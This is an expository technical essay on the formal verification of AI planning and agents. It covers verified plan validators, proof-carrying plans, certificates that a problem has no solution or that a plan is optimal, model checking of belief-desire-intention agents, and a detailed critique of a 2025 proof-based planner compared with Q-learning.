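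The validator has to test the preconditions at each step, because the final state alone can be misleading. If a program applied the effects of this faulty plan without testing preconditions, it would end with {agent at K, agent at G, agent has key, door open}, which contains the goal fact but puts the agent in two cells at once. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, to define a function that applies a plan's effects whether or not the preconditions hold. A separate definition requires each action to be applicable. The extension from single actions to whole plans is again by induction on plan length.

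### Who checks the checker?

Planners and validators usually read files written in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for action models and planning problems. The best-known PDDL validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox presented in 2004. Validators are much simpler than planners. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) gives this as the main reason for trusting them, because a small program is easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes.

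Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL sometimes confuses different facts. In their example, VAL accepts an action that requires P(OA, OB) in a state that contains P(O, AOB) instead. Run together, the object names spell OAOB in both cases. This bug let them construct incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions. The confusion between facts had not shown up on any of the competition problems, so years of testing on them would not have revealed it.

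VAL is written in C++ and contains many optimisations for speed, which can make it hard to see whether the code still matches the definition of a valid plan. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, to follow the definition more closely, but it is much slower and never terminates on some problems with circular type declarations.

Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this trade-off by writing two versions in Isabelle/HOL and proving them equivalent. The first is a short mathematical definition that a person can read. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 163 lines of code in INVAL and 224 in VAL, though the comparison is rough because the programs support different features. The second is an efficient algorithm, which they proved accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid according to the definition. Isabelle then generates an executable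 program from the algorithm.

The verified program is fast enough to use. In a competition domain called Visitall, its slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's, while INVAL's took about 39 times as long as the verified program's.

Abdulaziz and Lammich say that their proof does not cover the validator's parser, which reads the PDDL file, or its command-line interface. If the parser dropped a precondition, the verified code would check the plan against the wrong problem. One also has to trust Isabelle and agree that the 50 lines correctly define what PDDL means. Validators disagree about how to interpret one way of declaring types, so Abdulaziz and Lammich left it out. When an action adds and deletes the same fact, they delete first, as on the grid, and note that this seems to be the accepted reading.

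Verification has since spread to other kinds of planning software. The 2022 work on temporal planning provides a verified validator for plans whose actions take time and can overlap. A project page, *PDDL Plan Validator*, also lists a formally verified planner, which translates a planning problem into a logical formula and searches for a way to make the formula true. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans: a Resource Logic for AI Planning*, reported that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, and that developers' focus on speed makes the job harder. The lack of a verified planner hardly matters for a single plan, because a verified validator will catch the planner's mistake before the agent acts.

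### Plans that carry their own proof

A validator checks a plan, but a robot runs a program, and an error can creep in when somebody translates one into the other. Schwaab and colleagues make the plan itself the program. They use types, the labels by which a programming language rules out mistakes such as adding a number to a name. In Agda, a language whose types can express logical statements, the type of a plan can state what must hold before it and what will hold after it. On the grid, "open door" would have a type like this:

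agent at B, agent has key, door locked ⇝ door open, not door locked

When Agda type-checks a whole plan, it makes the same check as a validator, but a plan that passes is also an executable function with a proof of its type. Schwaab and colleagues do this for a four-action plan that stacks three blocks.

When the function runs in Agda, it changes only a list of facts. Connecting it to anything else requires an "action handler", the component that carries out each action. The soundness theorem applies to any handler that changes the world as the actions' types specify. For a robot, this again means assuming that the action model is accurate, which Agda can't check.

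Schwaab and colleagues also show that a careless action model can undermine the proofs. They define an action called "naughty", which has no preconditions and makes "hand empty" both true and false. A plan consisting of this one action passes the type check. But their framework also assumes that no state is contradictory, and combining this assumption with the action gives a proof of a falsehood in Agda. Anything follows from a falsehood in a logic like Agda's, so every other proof in the system becomes worthless. They conclude that any practical version must enforce consistency. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick built that requirement into the rules of their later system, which can also convert its verified plans into ordinary executable code, and they suggest running this code directly on robots.

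### When the answer is "no plan"

A validator can check a proposed plan but not the bare answer "no plan exists". Soundness doesn't help, because it covers only the plans a planner returns. According to *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, only an exhaustive search certifies that there is no plan, so an agent that gives up early hasn't shown that none exists. Even after an exhaustive search, other people have to trust that the search was complete.

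A planner can return a certificate, a proof that an independent program can check, so that its answer need not be taken on trust. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced certificates for unsolvable planning problems in 2017. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) report in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that the two kinds of certificate from Eriksson and her co-authors cover very diverse planning algorithms.

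One way to prove that a problem has no solution is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. Suppose somebody has taken the key off the grid altogether. Consider the property "the door is locked, there is no key, and the agent is not at G". Three checks are enough:

- It holds in the starting state.
- No action destroys it. The four steps among A, B and K only change which of those cells the agent is in. The two steps between B and G need an open door, picking up the key needs a key in K, and opening the door needs a key in hand.
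- It rules out the goal, because the goal is "agent at G".

So no plan of any length exists. The checker looks at each of the eight actions once and doesn't have to go through sequences of them. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* describes a Lean program that checks certificates in the Eriksson system and has itself been formally proved correct.

An unsolvability certificate can support a stronger safety claim than validating a single plan, because it covers every plan the agent could make. One gets such a certificate by setting a harmful outcome as the goal and proving that no plan reaches it. Suppose there are two copies of the thesis, and the file-management program can delete one only if the other exists. Each deletion then leaves a copy behind, so "at least one copy exists" is an invariant, and no sequence of valid actions can destroy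 the thesis. This is still a result about the action model, and somebody had to think of the thesis to check whether it could be destroyed.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Some planners are meant to return an optimal plan, one with the lowest possible total cost. A validator can confirm that the plan works and add up its cost, but it can't determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. Dold and colleagues extend the invariant method to this question by tracking the cost spent so far.

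On the grid with its key back in place, let every action cost 1. The forward search in the previous section found the smallest number of steps needed to reach each state: 0 for the start, 2 for having the key in K, 5 for standing at the open door, and 6 for G. The invariant is "the cost so far is at least the number listed for the current state". Dold and colleagues' certificate has to prove three lemmas about such an invariant:

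- **Initial state lemma.** The invariant holds at the start, where both numbers are 0.
- **Inductivity lemma.** Every action preserves it. An action adds 1 to the cost, and it never leads to a state whose listed number is more than 1 higher.
- **Goal lemma.** At the goal, the invariant implies a cost of at least 6.

A five-step plan would have to satisfy the invariant all the way to G and then violate it there, which is a contradiction. The six-step plan is therefore optimal.

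Dold and colleagues write all this as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. If b, k and l stand for "agent at B", "agent has key" and "door locked", the preconditions of opening the door become b + k + l ≥ 3. An existing proof checker, VeriPB, can process these constraints. Dold and colleagues show how to make A*, a standard search algorithm for optimal plans, record the proof as it runs. Recording slows the search by at most a constant factor, provided that producing the heuristic's part of the proof also adds at most a constant factor. A bug in A* might produce an invalid certificate, but a correct verifier would reject it, because the verifier relies only on the rules of the proof system. Dold and colleagues work out the method for two families of heuristics and conjecture that it covers most other planning techniques.

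An alternative to certifying each plan is to prove once that a heuristic is suitable for optimal search. *LeanPlan* (2026) does this in Lean for heuristics written by a language model. Each proof must show that the heuristic is goal-aware, meaning its estimate is 0 at the goal, and consistent, meaning the estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken. The delete-relaxation estimate on the grid has both properties. It starts at 5, falls by at most 1 per step and is 0 at the goal, so the goal must be at least five steps away. A heuristic with both properties never overestimates, whatever code computes it. In *LeanPlan*, the proof applies to the same function that the search runs, and a simple test at run time checks whether the theorem covers a given problem. Lean has checked the proof, so the language model's code needs no further trust.

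### Checking a whole agent program

An agent that keeps receiving new information can't always follow one fixed plan. Many such agents use the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program stores its beliefs (what it currently takes to be true), desires (what it is trying to bring about) and intentions (what it has decided to do). These everyday words are only labels for entries in the program's memory. Rules determine which intention the agent adopts, given its beliefs and desires.

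Validating one plan covers little of what a program of this sort can do, because its next action depends on its sensor readings. If a program receives three yes-or-no readings before each of ten decisions, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences of readings. Model checking covers all of them by exploring every state the program can reach, merging runs that arrive at the same state, and testing whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a run that violates the property.

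Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed this approach for belief-desire-intention programs. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), they use the MCAPL framework, which works for many agent languages, provided they have an interpreter written in Java. One of these languages is Gwendolen, whose programs are checked with the model checker AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out two practical advantages of using Gwendolen with AJPF. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, so nobody has to build a separate model of the agent's decisions, and it does so in advance, so the agent doesn't slow down.

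Suppose the agent on the grid has a camera that reports whether the door is open. A designer could use AJPF to prove that whenever the agent decides to step from B to G, it believes the door is open. If the programmer left this condition out of the rule for stepping to G, the model checker would find a run in which the camera reports that the door is locked and the agent decides to step to G anyway. With the condition included, the property holds for every possible sequence of camera reports, including wrong ones. The property therefore still holds when the camera reports that a locked door is open and the agent walks into it.

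This is why Dennis, Fisher and colleagues prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, which is weaker than proving that it never does anything unsafe. The weaker claim is useful because it separates errors in the agent's decisions, which the model checker can rule out, from errors in its information, which engineers have to look for by testing the sensors. But the guarantee depends on the agent's rules for forming beliefs about safety. A program that never forms the belief that an option is unsafe, such as the one that deletes the only copy of a thesis, satisfies the property whatever it does.

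The designer can also include the unreliability in the model. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a description of the agent into input for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. It also proposes letting the agent query PRISM during operation to compare the likely consequences of its options. The designer no longer has to assume that every action has exactly one outcome, but gets a probability instead of proof that something never happens. Suppose the camera reports a locked door as open once in 100 readings. If the agent takes two readings and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But if sunlight on the lens causes the errors, when one reading is wrong the other probably will be too, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

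## Does the 2025 comparison with Q-learning show that proof is safer than reward?

Checking preconditions keeps an agent's actions valid as long as its rules match the world. In an experiment in Patrascu's June 2025 paper, an agent that planned by proof took no invalid actions, while a Q-learning agent in the same gridworld took 905. These numbers are plausible, but they don't show that proof is safer than reward. The method can also prove that an agent will reach a goal it can't reach.

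### The agent and the experiment

Patrascu's grid has walls, keys, locked doors and a goal. The agent gets a key by entering its cell, and it can enter a door cell if it has the matching key. Every possible move is a rule:

P(s) ∧ Cond(s, s′) → P(s′)

Here P(s) means "the agent is in cell s", and Cond(s, s′) is whatever else the move requires, such as a key. The agent keeps a set Γ of facts it has proved, which at first contains only its starting cell. It then applies this update again and again until P(G), the goal, is in the set:

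Γ ← Γ ∪ {P(s′) : P(s) ∈ Γ and Cond(s, s′) ⊆ Γ}

On the earlier two-by-three grid, Γ starts as "agent at A". The next round adds "agent at B", "agent at K" and "agent has the key". The round after that adds "agent at G", because Γ now contains both "agent at B" and "agent has the key", though the two may not be true at the same time.

Patrascu trained the Q-learning agent for 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. He counted an action as invalid if the agent tried to walk into a wall or go through a locked door without the key.

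| | Planner | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 0 | 905 |
| Episodes needed | 1 | all 5,000 |
| Route | always the shortest | the shortest by the end of training |
| Explanation for each action | a chain of rules | none beyond the learned values |

The 905 invalid actions come to about 0.18 per episode. Patrascu concludes from these results that the method is safe, efficient and easy to interpret, and he recommends it for hospital robots, self-driving cars and the exploration of nuclear sites.

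A hospital robot would face three problems that he also concedes: proof search can take a lot of computation when there are many states, learning new rules may be slower than statistical learning, and turning sensor data into propositions is still unsolved.

The paper's text doesn't give the grid size, the rewards, the exploration rate or the number of training runs. Nobody seems to have published a reply or repeated the experiment.

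### The planner had the rules

The planner scored zero because Patrascu gave it a list of the possible moves and what each one requires. The Q-learning agent had no such list and had to learn by trial and error. If he had given it the same list as an action mask, a filter that removes invalid actions from a learned policy's choices, it would also have scored zero, while still learning from reward. The experiment therefore compares an agent that was given the rules with one that wasn't.

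The Q-learning agent's count of invalid actions depends a good deal on the settings. Take an agent that has already learned the best route on the two-by-three grid but still picks a random action one time in ten. At every step of that route, four or five of the six actions are invalid, so it takes about 0.46 invalid actions per episode, or 2,300 over 5,000 episodes. If it picks randomly one time in a hundred, the total falls to about 210, even though it has learned exactly the same things about the grid. Patrascu doesn't report the total with exploration switched off, which would be zero and is the figure that matters for a robot trained in simulation and then put to work.

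As far as Patrascu describes them, the invalid actions were also harmless and only wasted moves. To measure safety, he would have needed a hazard on the grid, such as a staircase that the agent can enter but shouldn't. A planner whose rules list the staircase as an ordinary cell could go down it, and all its actions would still count as valid.

A fair test could give both agents the rules. The Q-learning agent could then use them as a filter or practise in a simulation built from them, and the test would compare computing time and route quality. It could instead withhold the rules from both, so that the planner also has to discover what keys are for. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) comes closer to this second design, comparing Q-learning at several exploration rates with a "model-free" version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding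 shortest paths. Either test should count harm separately from invalid actions, both during and after training.

### When the reasoning agent also has to learn

A reasoning system and a Q-learning agent have met on more equal terms. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, tested both on seven small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, draws conclusions from uncertain evidence and revises them as more comes in. For each statement it stores two numbers:

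frequency = positive evidence / total evidence

confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + k)

The constant k is usually 1. If going right has worked in three of four attempts, the statement that it works has frequency 0.75 and confidence 4/5 = 0.8. After 75 successes in 100 attempts, the frequency is the same but the confidence is 0.99, so one more failure barely changes the frequency.

ONA, the version of NARS that Beikmohammadi and Magnusson used, started without a correct action model, so it too had to learn by trial and error. They ran each method ten times on each task, for 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better on CliffWalking, Taxi and FlappyBird. ONA did better on the FrozenLake tasks, including slippery versions where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. They judged the two methods comparable, with ONA more consistent, but noted that tuning Q-learning's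 settings for each task might have improved its results.

It was hard to treat ONA and Q-learning alike in this comparison. ONA doesn't assume that it must act at every step, so an earlier comparison gave the Q-learning agent an extra "do nothing" action. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson thought this might change the tasks, so they instead had ONA act at random whenever it recommended nothing. They also gave ONA less feedback, telling it only when it had completed a task. In CliffWalking, only the Q-learning agent received the heavy penalty for stepping off the cliff, which makes this a poor test of which method is better at avoiding cliffs. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson also didn't count invalid or harmful actions.

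In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding (2022) trained ONA and four reinforcement learners to balance a pole on a moving cart, then swapped the controls so that "left" moved the cart right. All five got drastically worse. When he swapped the controls back, only ONA returned to about its original level, which suggests that it had kept what it learned the first time. That is an advantage, but it didn't prevent ONA from failing when the controls changed.

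### A key that breaks

The experiment could be redone with better controls, but the logic has a more basic problem. Its update rule only adds facts to Γ, even though actions often make facts false. When the agent moves from A to B, "agent at A" stays in Γ although it is no longer true. Patrascu presents the rule as a strength because the agent never has to withdraw anything it has proved.

This is the delete relaxation. The planner in *The FF Planning System* (2011) solves the relaxed problem only to guide its search for a plan in the full one. Patrascu's update rule solves only the relaxed problem and treats its solution as the proof.

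This can go wrong with three cells in a row: S (the start), M and G (the goal). Door 1 is between S and M, and door 2 is between M and G. The agent starts with a key that fits both doors but breaks the first time the agent uses it.

| Round | Facts in Γ | The agent's real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at S, has key | in S with the key |
| 1 | at S, has key, at M | in M with a broken key |
| 2 | at S, has key, at M, at G | in M, with door 2 still locked |

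The method has now "proved" that the agent reaches G, but no sequence of actions gets it there. The error comes from the missing delete effect, so adding more rules of the same form won't fix it. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes the same error in a transport problem called Mystery, where each move uses a unit of fuel. In the relaxed version the fuel never runs out, so a relaxed plan can always take the shortest connection.

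### A key at the bottom of a drop

The method can also fail when keys last for ever. Suppose the agent starts on a ledge, L. The goal is next to the ledge, behind a locked door. The key is at K, at the bottom of a drop, and the agent can jump down but can't climb back up.

| Round | New facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at L | starting position |
| 1 | at K, has key | from L, the agent can drop to K, where it gets the key |
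| 2 | at G | from L, with the key, the agent can go through the door |

The last rule needs the agent to be on the ledge and to have the key. Both facts are in Γ, but they are never true together, because the agent can get the key only at the bottom and cannot get back up to the ledge. *FFRob* (2016), on planning for robots, describes relaxed states in which a variable has several values at once. Here the agent's position is both L and K. A validator would reject the resulting plan at the step involving the door only if its action model included the delete effects.

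Combining single-use keys with one-way paths makes the problem hard for any method. Viglietta (2012), in *Gaming is a hard job, but someone has to do it!*, proved that deciding whether a player can reach the exit in a game with these features is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

His proof uses a level with n locations, joined by one-way paths. Each location holds two keys, each path has a locked door, and the exit is behind n more doors next to the start. A player who visits k locations and returns to the start has found 2k keys and opened at least k doors, which leaves at most k keys. The exit requires n keys, so the player can finish only by visiting all n locations and opening exactly n doors on the way. This requires a round trip that visits every location once. Deciding whether a network allows such a trip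 is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

Patrascu's method lets a single key open every door in the level, so it does none of this counting. He gives the running time as O(|S| + |T| · k), where |S| is the number of cells, |T| the number of possible moves and k the number of conditions per move. If a method that fast were right about every level of this kind, it would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

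These features also appear in well-known games. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) applies Viglietta's result to *Zelda II*, which has locked doors, keys and drops too high to climb back up. The 2022 paper *The Legend of Zelda* lists the combination of keys, doors and ledges as NP-complete, and finds it in 16 of the 19 games it covers.

### What does intuitionistic logic add?

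Patrascu attributes the agent's safety to intuitionistic logic. With rules like his, classical logic would give the same results.

Each rule is a Horn clause, which has the form "if all these facts hold, then that fact holds", with no "or" and no "not". Miller (2021), in *A Survey of the Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Logic Programming*, remarks that Horn clauses are too weak to distinguish classical from intuitionistic provability.

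Applying the rules until they produce nothing new gives a set of facts, M. Every fact in M has a chain of rule applications behind it, which is a proof in both constructive and classical logic. In a situation where only the facts in M are true, the starting facts are true. Every rule is true as well, because any rule whose conditions were all in M would already have added its conclusion to M. All the premises are therefore true while any fact outside M is false, so classical logic can't prove a fact outside M either. Constructive and classical logic prove exactly the same facts, including the false conclusions about the breaking key and the drop.

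Patrascu says that his agent can act only when all the conditions for an action are met. The same is true of STRIPS and PDDL planners, which he contrasts with his method and describes as assuming classical logic. Those planners also use delete lists to remove facts that an action makes false, which makes them stricter than his method.

Patrascu's definition of a valid move has another gap. A move from s to s′ is valid only if the agent can prove P(s) → P(s′) from Γ. In both logics, a fact that has already been proved follows from any statement. Once the agent has been on the ledge, "agent at L" is in Γ, so it can prove "if the agent is at K, then it is at L", which is the formula for climbing out of the pit. Only the separate list of permitted moves rules out this climb, and it would do so without any logic.

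Linear logic would have avoided these problems, because it removes a fact once an action consumes it. Patrascu's references include Girard's 1987 paper on linear logic, but his rules don't use linear logic.

### The printed algorithm

Patrascu also prints a short recursive algorithm, which differs from the update rule. It takes Γ, the agent's current cell and the goal, and works as follows:

1. If the current cell is the goal, return it.
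2. Otherwise, go through the neighbouring cells in order. If the conditions for entering one are in Γ, add that cell to Γ and run the algorithm again from there.
3. Return the first route that reaches the goal, or report failure if no neighbour leads to one.

This version keeps track of the current cell, so it handles the drop correctly. No moves are available from the bottom, so it reports that route as a failure. It still handles the breaking key incorrectly, because nothing ever removes the key from Γ.

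As printed, the algorithm also never adds a key to Γ, so the agent can't open a door unless it starts with the key. Patrascu says elsewhere that his program adds new knowledge when the agent enters a key cell, so the program he ran presumably does more than the printed version. One could also repair the printed version by making the condition for the door "K is in Γ", since the algorithm adds K when the agent goes there.

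The repaired algorithm can still run for ever, because it never checks whether it has been somewhere before. Suppose that on the two-by-three grid it tries B before K. It goes from A to B, where the door to G is locked, so it can only return to A, where it tries B first again. This problem is familiar to programmers who use Prolog, a language based on Horn clauses. Miller notes that Prolog's depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before trying another, fails to terminate on some programs, and lists ancestor checking among the controls added to the language.

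To stop the loop and still find a plan, the algorithm needs to remember combinations of cell and keys, so that being at A with the key counts as different from being at A without it. Forbidding the agent from entering a cell twice would stop the loop, but the agent could not then find a plan on this grid, because it has to go from A to K for the key and then back through A to reach the door.

Even then, the route it finds may not be the shortest. Take four open cells in a square, with the start at the top left and the goal at the top right. If the algorithm tries moving down first, then right, then up, it will return a three-step route (down, right, up), even though the goal is one step to the right of the start. Patrascu reports that his planner always found the shortest path. That may be true of the program he ran and the grids he tried, but the printed algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

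Breadth-first search, which examines the nearest states first, does guarantee it, but may have to examine every combination of cell and keys. A grid with 100 cells and 10 different keys has 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 such combinations, and the same grid with 20 keys has almost 105 million. Patrascu's formula for the running time counts only the 100 cells.

### Several goals, unknown rules and possible worlds

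The paper's later chapters extend the method to harder settings, such as reaching several goals at once. The agent proves the goals one after another and keeps everything it has proved in Γ. The Sussman anomaly is a counterexample to this method. The goals are red on green and green on blue, and blue starts on top of red. The agent moves blue to the table and puts red on green. It then has to move green, which requires green to be clear. Green was clear at the start, so that fact is still in Γ, and the agent plans to move green onto blue with red sitting on it. The plan has the three moves of the correct solution in the wrong order. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* describes the same shortcut, in which a block still counts as clear after another is stacked on it.

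Patrascu introduces a "try" rule for moves whose conditions are unknown. The agent attempts the move and adds a new rule to its list only if the move works.

This is trial and error, which the method was supposed to replace. An agent that tries an unknown door may well find it locked, which is an invalid action by Patrascu's own definition. If the unknown action is a step off a ledge, the agent may not survive to record the result. Because the agent keeps no record of failures, nothing stops it from trying the same locked door again. A Q-learning agent would at least lower its estimate of that action's value.

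A success doesn't establish the right rule either. Suppose the agent goes through a door while carrying a red key and a blue key. The door may have needed the red one, the blue one, both or neither. If the agent records that no key is needed, it will later "prove" that a locked door is open and try to go through it. Patrascu says that the agent should accept only rules that work reliably, but he doesn't say how many successes that takes or how the agent works out which conditions mattered.

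For uncertainty about the current situation, he has the agent consider several possible worlds, each with its own set of facts Γᵢ, and requires that P(G) is provable in all of them. This gets the order of the requirement wrong. It says:

for every world, there is a plan that reaches the goal.

The agent needs something stronger:

there is a plan that reaches the goal in every world.

In the earlier example with two doors, at least one of which is unlocked, the goal is provable in both worlds, so Patrascu's condition is satisfied even though the agent doesn't know which door to choose. He adds that observations can narrow down the possible worlds, which would help if the agent can try the handles before committing, but the formula doesn't require this. The slip is odd in this paper because constructive logic is meant to separate knowing that something can be done from knowing how to do it.

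### Where the method does work

On the kind of grid Patrascu describes, the update rule correctly determines whether the goal is reachable. If keys never break, doors can always be reopened with their keys, and the agent can walk back along any path it has taken, then it can collect every key in Γ and still get to any cell in Γ. This is true at the start, when Γ contains one cell. It stays true whenever the rule adds a new cell, because the agent can gather the keys it has proved it can get, walk to the neighbouring cell, step across, and walk back afterwards. The chain of rules leaves out the walking back, so it isn't yet a plan, but a program can fill in the missing steps.

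Outside such grids, the method's result is still reliable when it finds no proof. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) states the general result that every plan for the real problem is also a plan for the relaxed one. So if the relaxed problem has no plan, neither does the real one. This also holds for breaking keys and one-way drops, as long as no action requires a fact to be false.

The method can therefore produce the unsolvability certificates described earlier. Suppose the goal is "agent on the staircase" and Γ stops growing without containing it. If the rules are correct, no sequence of valid actions can take the agent there. The final Γ is the certificate, and another program can check it by going through the rules once.

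## What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong?

The staircase certificate holds only if the rules are correct, and the soundness theorem also requires an accurate description of the starting state. For a robot in a real building, one of these assumptions will eventually fail. If the robot keeps checking the world, it can recover from many failures by replanning, but it can't undo a step that has already done damage.

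### Five ways for a valid plan to fail

In each of the following cases, the six-step plan on the two-by-three grid passes the validator but can still fail when the agent carries it out.

A precondition may be missing from the action model, like the door code that nobody listed. Adding the code fixes this case, but the key must also not be bent, the lock must not be frozen, and nobody may be leaning on the door from the other side. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The list of conditions for a real action to work has no natural end, so nobody can be sure it is complete. One common answer is to let the agent assume that nothing unusual is in the way until it has evidence to the contrary, which keeps the action model short enough to use. But "the door will open" is then an assumption that the agent may have to withdraw, and a proof that relies on it guarantees its conclusion only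 if the assumption is true.

An action can also have an effect that the action model omits. For example, the door might swing towards the agent and push it from B back to A. According to the model, the agent is still at B. When the agent next steps right, it moves from A to B, but if it doesn't look, it will record that it has reached G.

Other people can also change things. For example, a visitor might lock the door again. Every entry in the action model is correct in this case, but none covers the visitor.

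Some actions have random outcomes. If the lock jams one time in ten, the plan works 90% of the time. An agent that can try the door twice gets through 99% of the time, if one jam doesn't make the next more likely.

Finally, the agent may misread its sensors. If the camera reports a key in K when the key is somewhere else, the plan will fail even with a perfect action model.

### How sensor errors add up

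Small error rates matter a lot in grounding (deciding from sensor data which facts are true), because a plan can depend on many facts at once. Take a plan with 20 steps and 5 preconditions per step, and suppose the agent reads each of the 100 facts correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all of them correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. To get that up to 99%, the agent would have to read each fact correctly about 99.99% of the time:

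| Accuracy per fact | All of 20 facts right | All of 100 facts right | All of 200 facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

This also makes the qualification problem harder to avoid, because each precondition that a designer adds for safety is another fact the agent has to read.

The 37% is the chance that the agent makes no mistakes, which is not quite the chance that the plan works. If the agent misses a true fact, it may refuse an action it could have taken, which wastes time. It takes an invalid action when it perceives something false as true, and only this kind of mistake breaks the claim that the agent takes no invalid actions.

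The agent may also need fewer readings than there are preconditions. The six steps on the grid have ten preconditions, but the planner works out most of these from three starting facts (the agent is at A, the key is in K, the door is locked). If each reading is 99% accurate, all three will be right 97% of the time, whereas ten separate readings would all be right 90% of the time. But an agent that relies on the three starting readings never looks again, so it won't notice the visitor.

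Independence between errors is also a strong assumption, as the example of sunlight on the lens showed. In the extreme case, the agent reads all 100 facts correctly in 99% of runs and gets all of them wrong in the other 1%, so far more runs are free of errors than if the errors were independent.

### Checking during execution

In execution monitoring, the agent compares the world with its plan as it acts. The backward search on the grid produced a list of what must hold before each remaining step, and the agent only needs to check the entry for the step it is about to take. Before the last step, for example, it must be at B and the door must be open. The list also lets the agent skip steps that are no longer needed. If a visitor has already opened the door when the agent arrives at B, the conditions for the last step hold and the agent can skip "open door".

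When the check fails, the agent can replan by running the planner again from the state it now observes. If the door has pushed the agent back to A, the new plan has two steps, to B and then to G. If the visitor has locked the door, the agent still has the key and can open it again.

A jammed lock and a missing code are harder to tell apart, because both leave the door locked after the agent tries to open it. The agent should try again if the lock has jammed, but trying again is useless if the door needs a code. The planner will keep returning the same plan even then, because its action model still implies that the key is enough. If a lock jams one time in ten, it will jam three times in a row only one time in a thousand, so three straight failures are good reason to doubt the action model. The agent can respond to them only if somebody has given it a way to revise its rules.

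Monitoring also depends on the sensors, so a camera that reports a locked door as open defeats the check before the last step.

The bigger limitation is that monitoring usually finds a problem only after the step that caused it. The agent on the ledge, for example, can drop to the key but can't climb back. If its camera wrongly reports a key at the bottom, the agent drops, finds no key, and replans. Monitoring has worked, since the agent noticed the mistake, but the agent is already in the pit and the planner correctly finds that no plan exists.

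Before it acts, a planner can test whether its action model contains any way back from the state the action leads to. If there is none, the designer can require more evidence before the agent goes ahead. But this test also relies on the action model, which may be wrong. If the file-management program has an action called "restore from backup", it will treat every deletion as reversible, even if the backup has failed.

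### A household agent that plans from what it sees

An August 2026 experiment gives some idea of how often grounding goes wrong in practice. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works in two phases on simulated household tasks, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher.

In the first phase, the agent explores. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, uses the agent's current view to propose facts such as "the wineglass is on the kitchen table" and to choose where to look next. A separate program with fixed rules accepts or rejects each proposed fact. It accepts that an object is in or on something only if several viewpoints support this or the agent has confirmed it by handling the object. The model's general knowledge about where people keep wineglasses can therefore guide the search, but it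 can't add a wineglass to the agent's description of the room.

In the second phase, the agent plans without any new images. A language model writes the plan one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Before each token, a program finds the actions whose preconditions all hold in the predicted state and blocks any token that couldn't be part of one of them. A search procedure then tries many continuations of the plan and scores them with standard planning heuristics, including one based on the delete relaxation.

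Albinhassan and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome and 134 in another called ALFWorld. They used three sizes of the same model, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases, 4 billion parameters | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Both phases, 9 billion | 99.5 | 97.8 |
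| Both phases, 27 billion | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| 27 billion, choosing each action directly from images | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, choosing each action directly from images | 91.0 | 50.8 |
| 27 billion, precondition filter but no search | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| 27 billion, search but no precondition filter | 99.0 | 29.2 |

The models that chose actions directly from images had no action model, so part of the gap comes from only one side having the rules, as in Patrascu's experiment. The last two rows are a fairer test, because those agents planned from the same facts as the full method. In ALFWorld, an agent that took only actions the action model allowed, but didn't search, completed less than a third of the tasks.

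Albinhassan and colleagues say their validity guarantee carries over from the model to the environment only if the action model is sound and the first phase has matched each name in the plan to the right object. They add that planning from a single best guess about the room is exact only if the guess is correct about every fact the plan uses and each action has a fixed outcome. These conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than in a real kitchen where other people move things. The agent also carries out its whole plan without monitoring execution or receiving feedback.

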